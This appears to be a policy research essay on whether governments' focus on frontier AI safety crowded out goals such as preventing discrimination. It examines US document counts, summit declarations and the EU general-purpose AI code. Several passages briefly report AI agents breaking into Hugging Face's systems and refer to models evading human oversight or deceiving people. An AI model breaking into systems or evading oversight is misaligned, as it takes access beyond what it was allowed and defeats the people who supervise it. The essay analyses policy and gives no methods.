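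The catastrophic categories are also broad. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" covers cheaper malware and autonomous weapons as well as engineered pathogens, and "dangerous capabilities" includes skill at persuasion. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, so many mentions of these categories probably concern ordinary military matters. The study's appendix swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. This is probably an editing mistake, but if the model used the swapped definitions, weapons would have 160 mentions and fraud 112.

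Counting only detailed measures narrows the gap between catastrophe and discrimination. There are detailed measures on weapons in 48 documents and on discrimination in 37, and the same proportion of mentions includes such detail for both. Only two documents contain detailed measures on pollution.

No risk gets detailed treatment in more than half of the documents that mention it. The researchers suggest that some brief mentions may be symbolic, like the reassuring gestures Edelman described, but they accept that a text's length and detail cannot prove this. Even a detailed measure may not be enforceable. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored policies on how they deal with different categories of risk and found enforceable provisions in only 2 per cent of the combinations of policy and risk category. Nearly all of those were in two EU laws, the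 AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

The federal count also ends six months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it does not include the proposals for a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence. A new count would probably include more documents on loss of control.

### Races as a risk, competitiveness as a goal

The "competitive dynamics" category, which has 251 mentions in the table, covers the danger that companies or states racing to develop AI will release unsafe and error-prone systems. The count is therefore not proof that Washington's main concern is beating China. A bill that urges America to win the race shouldn't count unless it also treats the race as a hazard.

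It is doubtful that the model kept to this distinction. A model that over-attributes could easily have marked a bill about Chinese progress in AI as covering "competitive dynamics". Only 16 per cent of the mentions come with detailed measures, the lowest share among the widely mentioned risks, as one would expect if they were passing references to rivalry. Someone would have to read a sample of the 251 documents to check. Until then, the count is poor evidence of either worry about AI races or enthusiasm for them.

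The larger problem is that all 24 categories are risks, so none covers competitiveness as a goal. If a government's AI laws and policies did nothing but subsidize AI companies, this method would count them as covering no risks. It therefore misses the priority that many critics blame most for crowding out the others.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's own tags are more useful here because they also record what a law does. Human annotators apply the tags and a colleague checks them, so the results don't depend on the language model. The Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. More of these documents propose measures such as government support, meetings of interested parties or new institutions than mention any risk or harm. Most commission studies, support AI projects, assess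 impacts or call for further policy documents. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. The Observatory concludes that Congress may be more interested in harnessing AI than in dealing with its downsides.

Security is again the most common risk in the enacted laws, followed by reliability and then safety. Most of the 147 documents come from defence authorisation acts, which probably explains much of this order. "Safety" in these laws includes keeping military vehicles working without satellite navigation, as well as protecting people against AI-enabled biological attacks. The enacted laws are also only partial evidence of a competitiveness frame, because supporting military use of AI differs from supporting the AI industry.

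The results depend heavily on what is counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 AI laws enacted in 14 states between 2023 and 2025, but only one from Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a present harm, intimate deepfakes. By this count, Congress has hardly legislated on AI.

### Ethics inside a strategy for innovation

US federal documents took up competitiveness long before catastrophic risk. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 strategy papers, reports and similar texts that the government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on AI.gov. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and coded them paragraph by paragraph, and also analysed lawmakers' posts from those years.

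| Frame | Documents that use it | Documents in which it is the main frame |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

The documents mentioned ethics almost as often as innovation, and 36 used all three frames, but ethics was the main frame in less than a fifth of them. Schiff concludes that officials had "layered" ethics into a traditional strategy of economic and strategic advantage. Ethical aims were common in introductions and mission statements but rarer in the parts that proposed solutions. Although 41 documents mentioned fairness or bias, only about 16 per cent of the problems Schiff coded concerned fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups or the alignment of AI with human values. The most common problem was the danger of missing out on AI's benefits.

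The purpose of ethical aims also changed. A 2020 Commerce Department paper warned that suspicions of bias could slow society's adoption of AI, which makes fairness a way to spread the technology. A count of topics would miss this kind of displacement, as it would in the parliamentary speeches on jobs.

It isn't clear that ethics lost anything, though. Schiff points out that turning an abstract principle into an engineering standard may be how it gets into practice. Some of the strongest ethical commitments came from the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These documents also didn't drop a richer ethical agenda found in earlier ones. Schiff thinks the level of attention to ethics may have been unprecedented for technology policy.

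Catastrophic risk can't have pushed ethics into second place in these years, because expert concerns about it hardly appear in the 63 documents, even though Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had already given well-publicised warnings about AI. Schiff suggests instead that officials prefer problems with a technical fix, such as privacy, and avoid remedies that American politics does not easily accept, such as redistributive taxes. The 2026 federal study explains the gaps it found in much the same way: inequality and environmental harm raise questions of distribution on which interested groups rarely agree, whereas privacy and security fit established regulatory categories.

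Schiff did all the coding alone, and nearly all the documents come from executive agencies. A second coder might have separated ethics from innovation differently, especially for words such as "trust". But innovation's lead is large enough that moderate changes to the coding would not reverse it.

### State committees and African governments

American states have raised different concerns about AI from those of the federal government. In *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher compared the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with the same list of 24 risks.

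| Risk | Federal documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 11 of 18 |
| Lack of transparency | 24% | 9 of 18 |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 8 of 18 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 8 of 18 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 49% | 3 of 18 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 3 of 18 |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 3 of 18 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 18% | 2 of 18 |
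| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 1 of 18 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0 of 18 |

The state and federal percentages aren't directly comparable. A state report may survey the whole subject in 100 pages, while a federal "document" may be one section of a defence act, so state reports have room to mention more risks. The ranking of risks is more informative. Discrimination ranks first at the state level, with weapons and system security far behind.

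Most of the reports date from 2024, soon after the arguments over extinction. If that debate had driven discrimination off the agenda everywhere, discrimination should rarely appear in these reports. The difference more likely arises because Congress is responsible for defence, while states deal with schools, policing and much of consumer protection. This fits the idea that a goal can do badly in one venue and well in another.

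The states' enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause of crowding out. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed AI's benefits in a sector, and up to two for its risks. Across the 18 reports, government services scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The reports mentioned no risks in agriculture. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work, although 15 gave responsible governance. Only one report treated a race to develop AI as a risk, which shows that competitiveness can be a popular goal among states that rarely discuss competitive dynamics.

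Industry played a large part in some of these reports. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. The mix of contributors may plausibly have affected what the committee considered. But a committee set up to look for economic opportunities would also tend to invite companies, so the mix may be as much a result of the committee's priorities as a cause of them.

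The emphasis on growth is stronger still in Africa. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated the emphasis on development "high" in all fourteen strategies. They rated attention to safety, which they define to include disinformation, bias and privacy, high only in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies and low in six others, including Egypt's and Senegal's. Hardly any government discussed what they call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or AI systems with goals of their own.

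Iluobe and Selvan attribute this to a "catch-up imperative", the belief that AI can help poorer countries skip stages of development. Ethiopia's prime minister said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Governments short of money for clinics and electricity may reasonably put development first, but Iluobe and Selvan argue that disinformation and surveillance are already harming people in Africa, and that the choice between safety and growth is largely artificial.

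Their ratings can't settle that dispute, because a trade-off would show up as lower safety ratings where the emphasis on development was greater, and every strategy has the same rating for development. Nigeria and Morocco at least show that a strategy can be rated high on both. The ratings are also qualitative judgements of public documents, in which governments often promise more than they can deliver. Because most of these countries had no earlier AI policy, there is little sign that development displaced anything.

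### Why these counts cannot show displacement

All these studies describe what governments wrote about AI. Estimating what they would have written without an agreed priority is hard, partly because of how the researchers chose the documents.

Many of the texts in the American archive never became law. Of the documents on the MIT map that the language model classified as binding law, 43 per cent are in force or approved, 46 per cent are defunct, and the rest are proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The 684 federal documents also include both enacted and proposed texts. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and a senator can introduce one on pathogens and another on biased hiring in the same week. Crowding out is more likely later, when leaders choose which bills get floor time. A count made up mostly of proposals could therefore include many bills for both goals even if bills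 for only one ever reached a vote.

The study also gives every document equal weight, so one section of a defence act counts as much as a major executive order. The total presumably includes President Biden's order on AI, so it doesn't show the open reversal under President Trump.

Leaving out general laws probably makes some goals look more neglected than others. Title VII and the rest of civil rights law already forbid much of the discrimination that AI could cause, and pollution laws apply to power stations that supply data centres. No comparable older statute deals with an AI system that escapes its developers' control. To protect people equally against discrimination and loss of control, lawmakers would have to write more new text about loss of control. So the 87 documents on discrimination and the 38 on AI pursuing its own goals don't show which danger gets more weight in the law as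 a whole.

The lack of a timeline is the greatest obstacle to testing for crowding out with these counts. The federal study combines documents from six years and three presidential terms. Its 87 documents on discrimination could have appeared at a steady rate of about fifteen a year, or at forty a year in 2021 and 2022 with hardly any since. The second pattern would be consistent with crowding out after the 2023 statement on extinction, while the first would count against it.

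AGORA records when each document was proposed and when it last changed status, so researchers could separate the documents by year. They would have to allow for slow legislation, since some of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. A priority that Congress adopted in the summer of 2023 might not appear in enacted law until 2025, after the presidency and control of the Senate had changed hands.

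## What joint statements by governments name and omit

The counts of American documents have no timeline, but governments' joint statements at AI summits are dated and short enough to compare line by line. None of them is legally binding. For example, EU officials handled the Paris text of February 2025 as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The table therefore counts a goal as carrying a commitment if the signers promised a specific action or reported having started one. The last column lists goals that they only recognised, welcomed or took note of.

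| Text | Who signed | Goals with a commitment | Goals named without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Research and national policies on frontier risks | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, deceptive content |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Thresholds for severe risks, joint work by safety institutes, help for small firms, AI education | Human rights, privacy, energy use, retraining |
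| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | Public-interest AI, research on AI's energy use | AI safety, jobs, human rights, market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK and China | None | Access, growth, skills, science, energy efficiency, security |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies by 10 November; not the US or China | Shared testing methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting, protection of whistleblowers | Growth, innovation, liability for large-scale damage |

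### What the signers promised

The UK convened the Bletchley summit to plan for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights among the subjects that need attention, and describes them all as "critically important". But the agenda the countries agreed has two items, a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies to deal with them. The countries left the broader range of risks to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". A count of the topics in the declaration would therefore include bias, although the agenda contains no commitment on it.

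The promises on frontier risk were modest too. Governments could adapt their policies to national circumstances, and the only date they set was for a further meeting in 2024. Ten of the countries, the EU and a group of AI companies, but not China, supported a separate statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023).

Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration the following May. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the addition of innovation and inclusiveness to Bletchley's focus on safety the summit's biggest achievement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) also contains a longer statement by ministers, with a section on each of the three goals. The safety section is far more specific than anything at Bletchley. Ministers described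 models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. On pollution, they only encouraged companies to consider their energy and resource use. Bias, discrimination and fairness do not appear in any of the Seoul texts.

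In Paris, the signers named six priorities, including work, the environment, digital divides and the danger of market concentration. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they noted the launch of a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory that will study AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need for a network of observatories on jobs. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the thresholds for severe risks. The UK and the US did not sign. According to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, a British spokesperson said the UK would sign only what was in its national interest. The US gave no immediate reason.

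A year later in New Delhi, India "widened the lens" to economic development, in the words of The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list of endorsers has since grown to 92 and includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran. The text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signers take note of a charter on access to AI, a playbook on training workers and a network of scientific institutions, among other things. The only commitment they state is to advance their "shared aspirations". The text has a paragraph on the security of AI systems, but it does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "rights", "bias" or "privacy".

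The Paris Call concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and does not mention jobs, discrimination, privacy or pollution. Six governments signed it on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It remained open to other signatories, and by the next day the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The signers promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a system for warning one another of serious incidents, and developers promised to build ways to shut their models down.

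Those promises are heavily qualified. Developers agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. The wording also differs between official copies. The Canadian copy omits "verification" from the areas of consensus, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it.

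### Did frontier safety narrow the agenda?

The Bletchley agenda fits this reading, since the signers named many harms but planned work on only one kind. The two agreements France hosted support it more strongly. The first, in February 2025, covered jobs, energy and digital divides, and the second, 21 months later, covered only frontier models.

But the two French texts do not replace one another. Six of the nine governments on the Dutch list had also signed the 2025 statement, and nothing in the Paris Call required them to abandon it. Much had also happened between the two texts, including the attack on Hugging Face, and a meeting called in response to a new danger tends to produce a text about that danger.

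The sequence of summits between 2023 and early 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that safety priorities narrow the agenda. Frontier safety had its firmest place at Bletchley and Seoul, yet the agenda grew at Seoul and again in Paris. By New Delhi, safety had dropped out of it.

The Bletchley summit was also the first of its kind, so there was no earlier summit agenda on bias or jobs for it to displace. Later hosts used the format for other goals, and the Paris signers noted that they were discussing AI and energy at a summit for the first time. The declarations do not show whether diplomats would otherwise have spent the time on human rights or labour talks elsewhere.

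Discrimination is the most informative case. Of the five texts, only the Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, although critics often cite that summit as the one that distracted governments from it. If attention to frontier safety had been keeping bias out of these statements, bias should have returned when that attention receded, but the Paris and New Delhi statements both omit it. The Paris statement mentions human rights and gender equality but not privacy. Bias is more likely missing from these two statements because the hosts wanted to spread AI's benefits, or because signers disliked anti-discrimination rules, than because governments had agreed about catastrophic risks.

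### Did commitments weaken as the agenda widened?

Much of this reading is right. The number of signers rose from 29 at Bletchley to 60 in Paris and 92 in New Delhi, and the New Delhi text contains the weakest promises. The Paris Call, which has the fewest governments behind it, makes the most detailed promises. Negotiators can keep more of what they want in a text when they need fewer signatures.

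Commitments on frontier risk grew stronger from Bletchley to Seoul, where ministers set a rough deadline for their proposals on thresholds, and weakened only afterwards. Those made at Paris were weaker, but that summit also produced a platform and an observatory for goals that earlier summits had barely touched. "Wider but weaker" fits New Delhi well but the other texts only in part.

A change in the American position may explain what these statements omit as much as the breadth of the agenda does. The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements under President Biden. Under President Trump, it did not join the Paris statement or the Paris Call, but it endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention safety or risk. Indian drafters may have left those words out to win American support, or they may have wanted a text about development from the start. Earlier drafts could help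 settle this, because a late deletion would suggest a concession to a particular signer.

Governments hoped for proposals on thresholds by February 2025, but in November 2026 they still had no shared thresholds. This matters for the claim that frontier safety distracts from other regulatory goals, because an agreed priority can take staff and money from those goals only to the extent that governments work on it. On this evidence, the international agreement on frontier safety used summit and drafting time, but much less of anything else than the speeches suggested.

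### Human control as a point that rivals can accept

The newest proposal is narrower still. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs the G20, the forum of the largest economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

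1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute says present safety methods have "significant limitations", which gives the concern a technical basis. The guardrails don't mention discrimination, jobs or pollution. The phrase "a force for good" is vague enough that other governments could attach those goals to it or do nothing.

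The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Burnham needs a principle that both can accept. Their leaders have already used similar words. At the White House in September, President Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They still agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

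The next day, in a television interview about the talks, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him insisting that this had nothing to do with competition. Competition continued, however. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

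This is one official's spoken account, and its terms are vague. Bessent ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", which might not cover smaller ones. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds also counts as "involved". Burnham applied the phrase "human control" to AI that builds its successors, while Bessent applied it to the use of force. A G20 text that repeats the phrase without defining it could hide that difference, a problem Stix and Maas warned of with "responsible AI development".

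The understanding in Shenzhen probably crowded out nothing. Trump opposed global rules in general, so the two leaders were not going to agree on biased lending or job losses. The Manchester Compact might displace more, and the G20 has a baseline for comparison that the AI summits lack. In 2019 its members adopted AI principles that include fairness and inclusive growth. If the 2027 text drops those goals or mentions them only in the preamble, that would be some evidence of narrowing, unless the British presidency handled them in a separate agreement.

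### What governments did at home

A joint statement is good evidence of what its signers could agree to say in public but poor evidence of their national priorities. A single government can keep a goal out by refusing to accept it, and another government that cares about the goal can pursue it alone. Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an AI executive order that covered bias and jobs. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration and the next year adopted its AI Act, which has rules for hiring software, a subject that was not on the Bletchley agenda.

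Not signing a joint statement also reveals little about a government's priorities. Leaders of more than twenty countries called in September 2026 for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, and France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later France hosted the Paris Call, whose signers cited that appeal as groundwork. The UK's refusal to sign in February 2025 does not by itself show which of the six Paris priorities the British government objected to, if any, although it might look more like a statement of policy because the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same week.

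Governments can also pursue goals missing from summit texts through other international bodies. In September 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. It covers equality and privacy, and unlike the five summit texts, it legally binds the states that ratify it.

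## The EU code for general-purpose AI and the ranking of systemic risks

EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models to cover harm to people's rights as well as mass harm. Independent experts then turned those rules into detailed instructions for companies. Their first draft, in November 2024, required every company with such a model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Their third, in March 2025, let companies decide whether to do so. The drafts are public and dated, and the experts gave reasons for their choices, so displacement should be easier to trace here than in hearing transcripts or summit declarations.

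### What makes a risk systemic

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
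2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
3. It can spread at scale to the companies and people who use products built on the models.

Fundamental rights appear only in the second condition. Under a literal reading, a widespread harm to rights is systemic only if it is also specific to what the most advanced models can do. Much of the dispute over the code was about the word "specific".

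Recital 110, an introductory paragraph that explains the Act without imposing duties, lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among its examples of systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that this passage comes almost entirely from the code of conduct that the G7 countries produced in their Hiroshima process. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member. Critics had accused the Hiroshima process of concentrating on technical safety, yet the EU took its reference to bias from that process.

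Article 56 of the Act leaves the list of systemic risks to a code of practice. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the law. The Commission chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write it. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups also took part.

### Four versions of the list

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination | Other risks to rights |
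|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Mandatory | Signatories "may" add them |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; discrimination | Mandatory | Signatories consider them |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Optional | Optional |
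| Final code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories decide whether it is systemic | Signatories decide whether they are systemic |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed discrimination as a systemic risk alongside weapons and loss of control. Discrimination later lost its place on the list. Even while it was included, CDT (2024), the European office of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to rights.

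The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) explained how the chairs had chosen the risks. A risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, companies should be able to assess it in the model itself, and major international frameworks should recognise it. The chairs also looked for harm that would be fast, irreversible or likely to cascade. Discrimination stayed on the mandatory list, but its description now referred to "model propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave, whereas the entry on manipulation referred to high-impact capabilities. The new description of discrimination therefore fitted the chairs' first criterion badly.

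This second draft includes discrimination among the five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to an optional list that also includes privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and damage to the environment. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) wrongly dates this downgrading to the second draft.

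The move mattered because several of the code's strongest measures applied only to the risks on the mandatory list. For each of those, a company had to define levels of risk, including one it would consider unacceptable, and have a process for deciding not to release a model that its safeguards could not make safe enough. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified. A company that never selected discrimination would not have to set a level of bias at which it would hold a model back, and outside assessors would not have to look for bias.

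### What the final code restored

The final code dropped the optional list. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories now first list possible risks from five types, including risks to fundamental rights, and must then analyse whether each is systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the end of a hierarchy that they think contradicted the Act, but they want later revisions to add new types of rights risk, such as discrimination.

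Part of the hierarchy remained. Gil Gasiola (2025) notes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the final text still has a default list, with the same four risks as the third draft. A company cannot exclude biological weapons from its assessment, but it can conclude, after analysis, that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Rights therefore regained a place in the procedure, but discrimination did not regain the status it had in December 2024.

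How much that matters depends on what companies write in their assessments and how closely regulators read them. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, as that year ended. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so they may not have analysed many older models yet.

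Signatories must document their analysis of other risks in reports to the AI Office and publish summaries. If several classify discrimination as systemic and set limits for it, little protection will have been lost since the second draft. If none does, leaving discrimination off the default list will in practice have excluded it. The argument that safety priorities displace other goals would also be weaker if a regulator challenged a company for leaving discrimination out, because the code would then protect rights in a way its list of risks does not suggest.

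### Whether discrimination is specific to advanced models

The chairs' main legal argument was that a systemic risk has to result from high-impact capabilities. The Act's wording supports them, since that condition comes first in the definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this adds a second test, because each harm must be linked to the model's advanced abilities even after the model has crossed the Act's threshold for systemic risk. CDT points out that the Act describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

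CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and others, makes a similar argument from Article 51, which lets the Commission classify a model by its impact. But Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, not which risks their providers have to assess, so it supports the critics only indirectly.

Recital 110 is better evidence for them because it names discrimination as an example of the kind of risk the Act is about, though it doesn't prove that discrimination is systemic in every advanced model. The third draft let companies select discrimination if they judged it specific to high-impact capabilities. That is compatible with the recital, but it left out a harm that lawmakers had named unless a company judged that it qualified.

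Negotiators of the Act also objected in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president. They wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between Parliament, member states and the Commission, and called the narrowing dangerous and undemocratic. The letter is good evidence of what they thought they had agreed, but it does not change the text they agreed to, which includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

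The connection between capability and discrimination is stronger than the third draft implied. CDT cites research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. The research covers only one dialect, and smaller models are also biased, so it shows that greater capability can make discrimination worse, not that only advanced models discriminate.

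Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the company's comments on the first draft, offers a better example. A welfare office might rely on a model because it can summarise a person's entire history well enough to decide whether they should receive unemployment benefit. No office would trust a weak model with this, so the model's ability exposes claimants to its bias. On this reading, large-scale discrimination meets the first condition.

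The chairs also applied the condition unevenly. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face found no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models plays a major role in online misinformation, but manipulation remained a mandatory risk. In the second draft, the entry on loss of oversight covered tendencies, such as evading supervision and deceiving people, as well as capabilities. The definition allowed but did not require the chairs to leave out discrimination.

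### Whether companies can measure it

The second draft's criteria favoured risks that companies could assess in the model itself and that others had already assessed. Discrimination met these criteria in December 2024. Difficulty of measurement can therefore explain its removal only if the chairs changed their minds over the next three months, and bias did not become harder to measure in that time. The joint letter mentions that the engineering consortium MLCommons had already published a list of hazards for testing general-purpose models.

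The chairs reasonably argued that the risk of discrimination depends on how a model is used. A company can give its model identical job applications under different names and measure whether the model's recommendations change. But it can't know whether an employer will use the model to choose staff or to write advertisements, and the law treats those uses differently. Hugging Face, which wanted more attention to unintentional harm, agreed that large-scale discrimination is hard to link to measurable features of a model without considering a particular use.

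Other risks on the list also had problems by the same standard. Hugging Face thought that cyber offence was the only one of the four concrete enough to measure well, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The chairs were right to keep loss of control on the list, even though there was no agreed way to measure it yet. They rightly treated the severity of the harm as a reason to start work on one, but they did not make the same allowance for discrimination.

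Existing company practice also affected the list. In the joint letter, CDT and its co-signatories quote the chairs as saying the approach would make compliance "as easy as possible" by using safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". They reply that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited was meant to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's frameworks omit bias. Hugging Face had predicted this difficulty in 2024, writing that large developers would be more willing to accept categories they had chosen themselves.

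The frameworks themselves came from a focus on catastrophe. Companies that saw weapons and loss of control as the danger of advanced AI had built tests for those harms, so those harms then looked like the ones a code could realistically address.

### Whether other laws cover it

The third draft said that the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", citing the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. If those laws protected people equally well, removing the risk of discrimination from the code would have moved the goal of preventing it to other laws without displacing it. CDT examined each of these laws.

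The AI Act's rules on systems are the most important of these, because they cover high-risk uses such as hiring. Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a program that ranks job applicants. The firm must manage only those risks to fundamental rights that it can reasonably reduce through the program's design or by giving adequate technical information. CDT argues that this duty would usually not cover bias inside the underlying model. That goes somewhat too far, since the firm can test the program's rankings, change its instructions or choose another model. But the firm can't retrain the original model, and the third draft did not require the model's developer to tell the firm how it had checked the training data for bias.

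The Act does not class many uses as high-risk, so a chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women than to men might fall outside its rules on bias. The EU has also since postponed the high-risk rules, so part of the protection the chairs relied on has not taken effect.

The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models would not be covered. The Digital Markets Act covers a few designated large firms and contains no duties specifically about fundamental rights, so it is a poor substitute. The GDPR is the best of the three for privacy, although regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model.

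Ada Lovelace Institute director Gaia Marcus compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators test once instead of checking every car that contains them. The analogy supports testing for bias at the source, where one company can fix a fault that thousands of others would inherit. It is less helpful for harms that depend on how a model is used. Preventing discrimination requires rules for both the model and its uses. The chairs' argument justified leaving some of that work to other laws, but not making all of it optional for the model's developer.

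### Pressure from companies as the alternative explanation

Companies had strong reasons to want a shorter list. Torchio and Goodgeri report that industry, and foreign companies in particular, opposed strict measures and repeatedly said they would not sign the code. They also cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that companies had privileged access to the Commission. A voluntary code does little if the largest developers refuse to sign it, so these threats gave companies leverage. The signers of the joint letter feared that the threats had put the chairs under "huge pressure" to shorten the code. By September 2025, only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

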